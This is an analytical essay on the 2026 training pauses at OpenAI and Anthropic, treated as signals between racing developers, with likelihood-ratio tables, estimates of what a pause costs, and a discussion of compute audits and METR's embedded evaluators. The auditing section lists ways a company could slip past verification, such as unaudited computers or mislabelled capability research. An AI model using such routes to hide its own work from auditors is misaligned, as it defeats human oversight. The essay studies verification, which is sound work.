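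Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises the theory for encouraging a race. Anthropic says that it can do more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, so it races for the lead, which encourages its rivals to race as well. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" and doesn't think that spreading them is worth a faster race. He adds that a company in second place could still set an example, as Amodei concedes.

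Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead to stay true to its mission. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes left it no choice in ways outsiders couldn't easily see. This last possibility matters most for signaling, because a forced pause looks the same to outsiders as a voluntary one.

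### Suspicions about the timing

Readers soon suggested reasons why the delay might have been convenient. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Heather A. Cam, pointed out that a new Congress would take its seats about six weeks later and wondered whether the delay was a "fake out". Amodei's essay was largely a proposal for legislation, and a company that has just slowed down is in a better position to ask lawmakers to slow everyone. He would probably agree, since he presented the company's actions as first steps towards the law he wanted. A developer intent on racing would have the same motive if it wanted favourable rules, though those rules would also limit the pace of its own work.

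The share sale is harder to interpret. Anthropic's stock began trading on 19 November, in an offering that raised $81 billion, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The announcement could not have helped to attract buyers to the offering, but it also could not reduce the amount raised, so the delay put less money at risk than it would have a month earlier. Shareholders could still sell, though, and the company may want to raise money from them again.

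RogerDearnaley, the commenter who defended Anthropic's general strategy, thought slowing down had become easier because OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic to its safety problems in the autumn, and Chinese companies were also falling behind. The commenter attributed the Chinese companies' lag to American companies making it harder to copy their models by training on the models' answers. The claim about OpenAI may slightly overstate its delay. OpenAI's two stops with known lengths add up to 25 days, against Anthropic's 42, though the hold on OpenAI's largest run would add to its total. If the claim is roughly right, Anthropic could delay its next model without losing much ground to its nearest rival.

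A racer would then lose less by delaying too. But there is also some reason for hope, because a conditional cooperator should be more willing to slow down when its rival has just done so, whatever the rival's reason.

Jacob Young, replying to the commenter who suspected "safety-washing", argued that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would probably expose Anthropic if it were using the delay as cover. This is plausible for an outright lie, but less so for a real delay that would have happened anyway, because few employees would know enough about the reasons to be sure.

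### Two essays on one day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, but before passing each one, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards.

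The two essays have much in common. Amodei also wanted to block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down hurt them. Someone who saw only the date might conclude that OpenAI had answered Anthropic within a day.

There are better explanations for the date. Pachocki had proposed the central idea of OpenAI's essay the week before, along with his company's figures, so OpenAI was developing its own plan. Landymore (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. That made it a natural day for OpenAI to publish an essay about the future of AI. OpenAI may have hurried the essay out when it saw Amodei's, but it had probably written most of it already.

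OpenAI did not announce any new restraint. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to those that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In their essay, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore responded to Altman's worry about the speed of progress by wishing that someone could do something about it.

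OpenAI cited its own September pause as evidence that it was serious and as an example of what it had lost by being cautious. It argued that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones are not left behind. A company that believes it has already made a sacrifice may not feel obliged to respond to its rival.

The companies' explanations don't support reading the four pauses as a successful exchange in the style of GRIT, even though the pauses alternated between OpenAI and Anthropic, starting with OpenAI, and the last was the longest. OpenAI attributed its September stop to an incident and Anthropic attributed its November delay to its own standards. Neither mentioned the other's pause as a reason. Competition law may have encouraged them to leave it out. But Kaplan said he was "responding in kind" when he published Anthropic's training figures four days later, so the companies can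 acknowledge responding to each other when they want to.

There is still little evidence on how other rivals responded. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, wrote on 1 December that Anthropic wanted other companies to do the same, and asked whether any would. Two days later, Rojas described OpenAI and Google as keeping up their frequent updates, and reported no matching delay. Companies had had less than a week to reconsider their training schedules, and a rival might slow down without announcing it. If no rival has announced a delay by the time Anthropic starts pretraining, that will be stronger evidence that none is following.

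Chinese developers had particular reason to hesitate. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also argued that the United States had other ways to restrain China and asked Congress to pass three bills for that purpose, as Mowshowitz notes. Chinese developers could see that Anthropic wanted to slow them down for much longer than the six weeks it was slowing down itself.

### How many racers would have done the same?

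In the earlier example, the rival was initially 30% confident that it faced a cooperator and needed a likelihood ratio of at least 3.5 to hold back too. The table applies that test to the four pauses. The percentages are rough judgements, and a rival with better information might choose quite different ones.

| Pause | Cooperators that would pause | Racers that would pause | Likelihood ratio | Rival's confidence, starting from 30% |
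|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 37% |
| Anthropic, disclosed in September | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| OpenAI, September | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 32% |
| Anthropic, November | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 52% |

In August, OpenAI had suffered an incident, its policy called for a pause, and it had reason to expect the government to step in if it did nothing. Most racers would have stopped for a while under those conditions. Some might not have, because a racer could have put off deciding that Astra might be critical.

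No policy clearly required Anthropic's first pause, because in February the company had withdrawn its general commitment to pause. That makes the pause a slightly more informative signal than OpenAI's. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and even a developer intent on racing would then want to show investors that it had its models under control.

The September stop ranks lowest, although it was the broadest. It followed OpenAI's second public failure in three months, and continuing to train would have risked a worse one. The share-sale motive was weaker by then, because Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, but concern for its own security would have been enough reason to stop.

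The November delay was prompted by neither an incident nor a clear prior rule. Many sincere cooperators would not have delayed in those circumstances, which is why the figure for cooperators is only 50%, but racers would also have been less likely to delay. If half of cooperators would delay, a rival needs to believe that no more than about 14% of racers would.

Several small doubts can together use up that allowance. In a hypothetical case, no racer would delay on purpose, but any developer might delay for one of four unrelated reasons: late chips, a natural gap between training stages, a wish to impress Congress, or a lead large enough to spare the time. If each reason has an independent 5% chance of applying, the chance that at least one applies is about 19%. Then 19% of racers and 59% of cooperators would delay, so a cooperator would be about 3.2 times as likely to delay as a racer. A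 rival that initially saw a 30% chance that the developer was a cooperator would raise its estimate to about 58% after a delay, just short of the 60% it needed.

Anthropic could remove some of these doubts by letting its outside evaluators confirm that the chips were ready in November and that it had scheduled the run for that month. Evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to check both without revealing much to competitors.

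A rival can also count a company's pauses together. If Anthropic's two pauses were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply to 3.75, and the rival's confidence would rise from 30% to about 62%. OpenAI's two would raise it only to about 39%. But the pauses are not independent. A racer that wanted to look responsible in September would probably still want to in November, so the true figure for Anthropic is lower. A Chinese developer that began at 10% would reach only about 29%, even with the full ratio of 3.75.

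The calculation for November also assumes that Anthropic completes the six-week delay. By 5 December, at most about five weeks of it had passed, and rivals had known about it for five days.

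## What a pause costs and how much of it a rival can see

To judge Anthropic's six-week delay, rivals need to know roughly what it costs the company and whether the company has really stopped pretraining. Both are hard to find out from outside.

### How close the developers are

A developer loses more from a delay when its competitors are close. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests, and the scores show when each developer reached a given level.

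| Model | Developer | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 145.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 149.9 |

In November 2025 Anthropic's best model was level with the one OpenAI had released three and a half months earlier. By the end of the year no Chinese model on the list had matched OpenAI's o3, so Chinese developers were more than eight months behind on this measure.

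These gaps are uncertain. Given the margin of error, Claude Opus 4.5's score could be anywhere from 146.6, about the level of o3, to 152.6, slightly above the model OpenAI released that December. Anthropic could therefore have been anywhere from seven months behind OpenAI to not behind at all.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. On the paper's own scale, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so all ten were within a little over four months of each other. These figures are a year old, but they roughly agree with the estimates Amodei gave in November 2026.

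METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Six weeks may therefore bring as much progress now as 12 weeks did in that earlier period. If rivals have sped up too, a developer that pauses for six weeks falls further behind in ability than it would have in 2024.

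### Chips, customers and staff

A developer pays for its chips whether or not it uses them, but it can usually use them for something else during a pause. Suppose the chips reserved for a delayed training run cost $10 million a day. Leaving them idle for six weeks would waste $420 million. If the developer used them to serve customers instead and earned $7 million a day, it would lose $126 million.

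*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a slowdown that relies largely on moving computing power from making models more capable to serving customers. In its hypothetical example, a company cuts the share it spends on making models more capable from 66% to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from about a fifth to about half. The added revenue would make the slowdown easier to afford, but it would also weaken the signal if developers that intend to keep racing could earn the same money.

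Lost revenue is harder to estimate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) calculates a "Red Queen rate" of 2.3 to 2.8 log points a year. If demand for an unchanged model falls at that rate while better models come out, the model loses 23–27% of its demand in six weeks. The developer as a whole would probably lose a smaller share, because the figures are for single versions of a model and some customers switch to another of its versions.

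A pretraining delay also wouldn't stop Anthropic from selling and improving its existing models in December. Most of the loss would come later, when the next model arrived six weeks late.

A developer that moves staff to safety work loses the research they would otherwise have done. That loss could be large even though AI now does much of the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, but that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. The loss is smaller if the safety work also makes the models more useful, or if the staff soon return.

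### Better methods during the delay

A developer that continues its research during a pause can make up some of the lost progress. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed more than added computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and researchers do need a great deal of it to find better algorithms. A developer that postpones one large training run but continues its experiments therefore keeps an important source of its progress.

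Ho and colleagues estimated how fast algorithms improve. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* according to

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of extra computation and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

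At that rate, a developer's methods become about 1.23 times as efficient in six weeks (6^(6/52)). A run delayed from November to January would then do as well as a November run that used 23% more computation.

With that, the model gains about 0.034 units on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, not 23%, while the frontier as a whole advances by about 0.063 units. Better methods make up a little over half of the delay, so the developer's next model is just under three weeks behind where it would have been. Amodei's forecast for the delay seems slightly more pessimistic.

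The calculation leaves out several things:

- **The estimate is very uncertain.** Across three families of Meta models, the yearly gain ranged from nothing to a factor of 50. The corresponding gain over six weeks would be between nothing and 57%.
- **Research may slow down.** If moving staff to safety work reduced its speed by a quarter, the gain would fall from 23% to about 17%. Some methods also need testing at full scale, which the developer can't do while it waits.
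- **The delayed model can't help.** Developers use each new model in research on the next one, so a late model also delays that help.
- **Methods may now improve faster.** METR is confident that the recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computation. If methods were improving twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated, or by a factor of 36 a year, the gain over six weeks would be about 51%.

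The same formula gives a 7% gain over the 14 days that Anthropic waits before using a new frontier model in capability research. But the company's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the company loses only the speed that the new one would have added. If the new model made research 20% faster, Anthropic would lose about three days' work.

### Saving up progress

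A developer that knows when its pause will end can use the time to collect data, test methods on small models and get chips ready for a larger run. With methods improving sixfold a year, they would be about 51% more efficient after a 12-week pause and nearly two and a half times as efficient after six months. A rival that had stopped its experiments as well as its large training runs would not make this gain, and would see the first developer jump ahead when both resumed.

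The developer can't recover everything it gives up, though. Computing time lost while chips sat idle in December can't be regained in January, and customers who left may not come back. Employees can't learn from using a model that doesn't exist yet. So the developer still loses something in a pause with a known end, but less than the number of weeks suggests.

OpenAI's hold in August shows how hard it is to separate caution from preparation. The company used smaller runs to test its safeguards, and those runs presumably also taught its researchers something about how to make the largest one succeed.

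A developer might do better to announce an end date and limit its first training run after the pause than to leave the date open. An open date would make planning harder, but rivals would lose a simple test of whether the developer kept its word. To cancel a 23% gain in efficiency, the developer would have to use about 19% less computation in that first run than it had originally planned.

### What shows from outside

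Rivals can look for signs of training in a developer's electricity use, chip purchases, staff and releases. The table gives a rough judgement of what they could learn about each kind of work.

| Activity | Signs visible from outside | Why they may mislead | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | High power use at a large site for weeks | The same chips may be serving customers | Whether a run has started |
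| Reinforcement learning | Very few | Much of the work consists of generating answers, as for customers | Training records and changes to the model |
| Small experiments | Almost none | They fit easily among other work | Detailed logs of each job |
| Internal use of models | None until someone reveals it | The public may never see the model | Who had access, when and for what |

Electricity use is most informative when it falls sharply, but a developer has little reason to let that happen. If it gives customers the use of its training chips, as Dean and Larsen suggest, the site may use about as much power as before. Chip purchases show only how much a developer could train. A rival might hear that pretraining staff had moved to safety work, but would find it hard to tell whether they had stopped helping their old teams.

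Outsiders often can't work out how much computation went into a model even after its release. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a guess of about 10^27 operations for Mythos, based on Anthropic's total chip supply, but notes that reliable estimates for recent models don't exist. Kaplan has since said that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

Releases don't reveal much either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the view that Anthropic had made one jump and then returned to its old pace. The unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible, but a rival that watched only releases would have missed that evidence.

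### Auditing computing power

Dean and Larsen propose that companies keep records detailed enough for an outsider to check. The scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs all its computing work, including who started each job, which chips it used and for how long.
2. It sorts the work into categories, such as serving customers, research on capabilities and other research, and estimates how many chips were idle.
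3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error.
4. An independent auditor verifies them.

The logs also record which AI agent started a job, so an auditor can trace experiments that no human launched directly. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company said were not about capabilities, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked.

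Random sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating. If 10% of the computing power in the exempt category actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would be about 45%. Three disclosures during a six-week pause would raise that chance to about 84%, provided that the auditor could recognise a mislabelled project.

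That last condition may be the hardest to meet. Dean and Larsen admit that capability research is hard to define, and that the basic version of their scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They worry most that companies would use computers outside the audited system or misclassify capability research, either of which can happen without an outright lie. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the rules.

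If the margin of error is 6% of a company's total computing power, an auditor could easily distinguish the company that uses 20% for capabilities from the one that uses 66%. A pretraining delay is a smaller change. If the postponed run would have taken 5% of the total, its absence would fall within the margin of error, and the auditor would have to look for the run itself.

Small experiments create another gap. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. This keeps the definition simple, but a small experiment can sometimes produce a valuable idea. Their approach is reasonable if Kaplan is right about how important computing power is to research, though a suspicious rival might not want to assume he is.

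### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than publishing totals by letting outsiders work in its offices. Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step" for verifying any promise about pace, and compared them with supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it examines. Six METR staff have equipment and desks at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's risk team.

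Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may disclose that it removed information and say whether its conclusions depended on that information.

METR's first large assessment began on 12 August, before this programme, and ran until 29 October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and studied internal records of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used for each. Evaluators with this access could probably tell whether a large run had stopped.

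The assessment shows that outsiders can correct the impression a company gives. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that a factor above two seemed plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

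It also shows the limits of the arrangement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check was the most relevant to a partial pause. In September, Anthropic had said it wanted outside evaluators to monitor measurements of this kind.

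METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. It acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A sceptical rival might therefore wonder whether METR would report a pause that it found was not genuine. METR's willingness to disagree publicly about the warning threshold is some reassurance.

METR published both documents on 5 November, more than three weeks before Anthropic announced its delay, so neither covers whether pretraining has stopped. An assessment that takes 11 weeks would also come too late to help rivals respond to a six-week pause. But checking whether a particular run has started should be much quicker than estimating the pace of research.

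### Proof and secrecy

Even an imperfect inspector could make the signal strong enough. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of mistaking a developer that was still training for one that had stopped cut the likelihood ratio to about 2.3, below the 3.5 the rival needed. If an inspector reduced that chance to 5%, the ratio would be about 3.9. The ratio would stay high enough as long as the inspector was wrong about no more than 7% of the developers that kept training.

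An inspector could give rivals this much information by stating only that no pretraining run above a certain size had started between two dates. Anthropic justified its redactions by saying that the details could speed up other developers, but this statement would reveal few details of that kind.

A developer can fairly safely prove that it has stopped a training run, but rivals would still be uncertain how much progress it had given up. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A rival would need much of this to work out how far the developer's methods had improved during the pause, and therefore how much it had given up. The developer can't prove this without revealing information that would also help the rival catch up.

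Nuclear inspectors could use a seismometer to detect an explosion without learning how the bomb worked, but an inspector who reads training logs may learn which data and methods a developer uses, and could take that knowledge to a later job. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the work and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's contributions.

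Rivals also have to trust the inspector. American developers already know METR. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the access it had earlier in the year to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If those companies agreed, METR could check all four at the same time and confirm a joint pause without passing one company's records to another. A Chinese developer would have less reason to trust a Californian non-profit and might want to choose the inspector itself, but Anthropic would probably find that inspector much harder to accept than METR.
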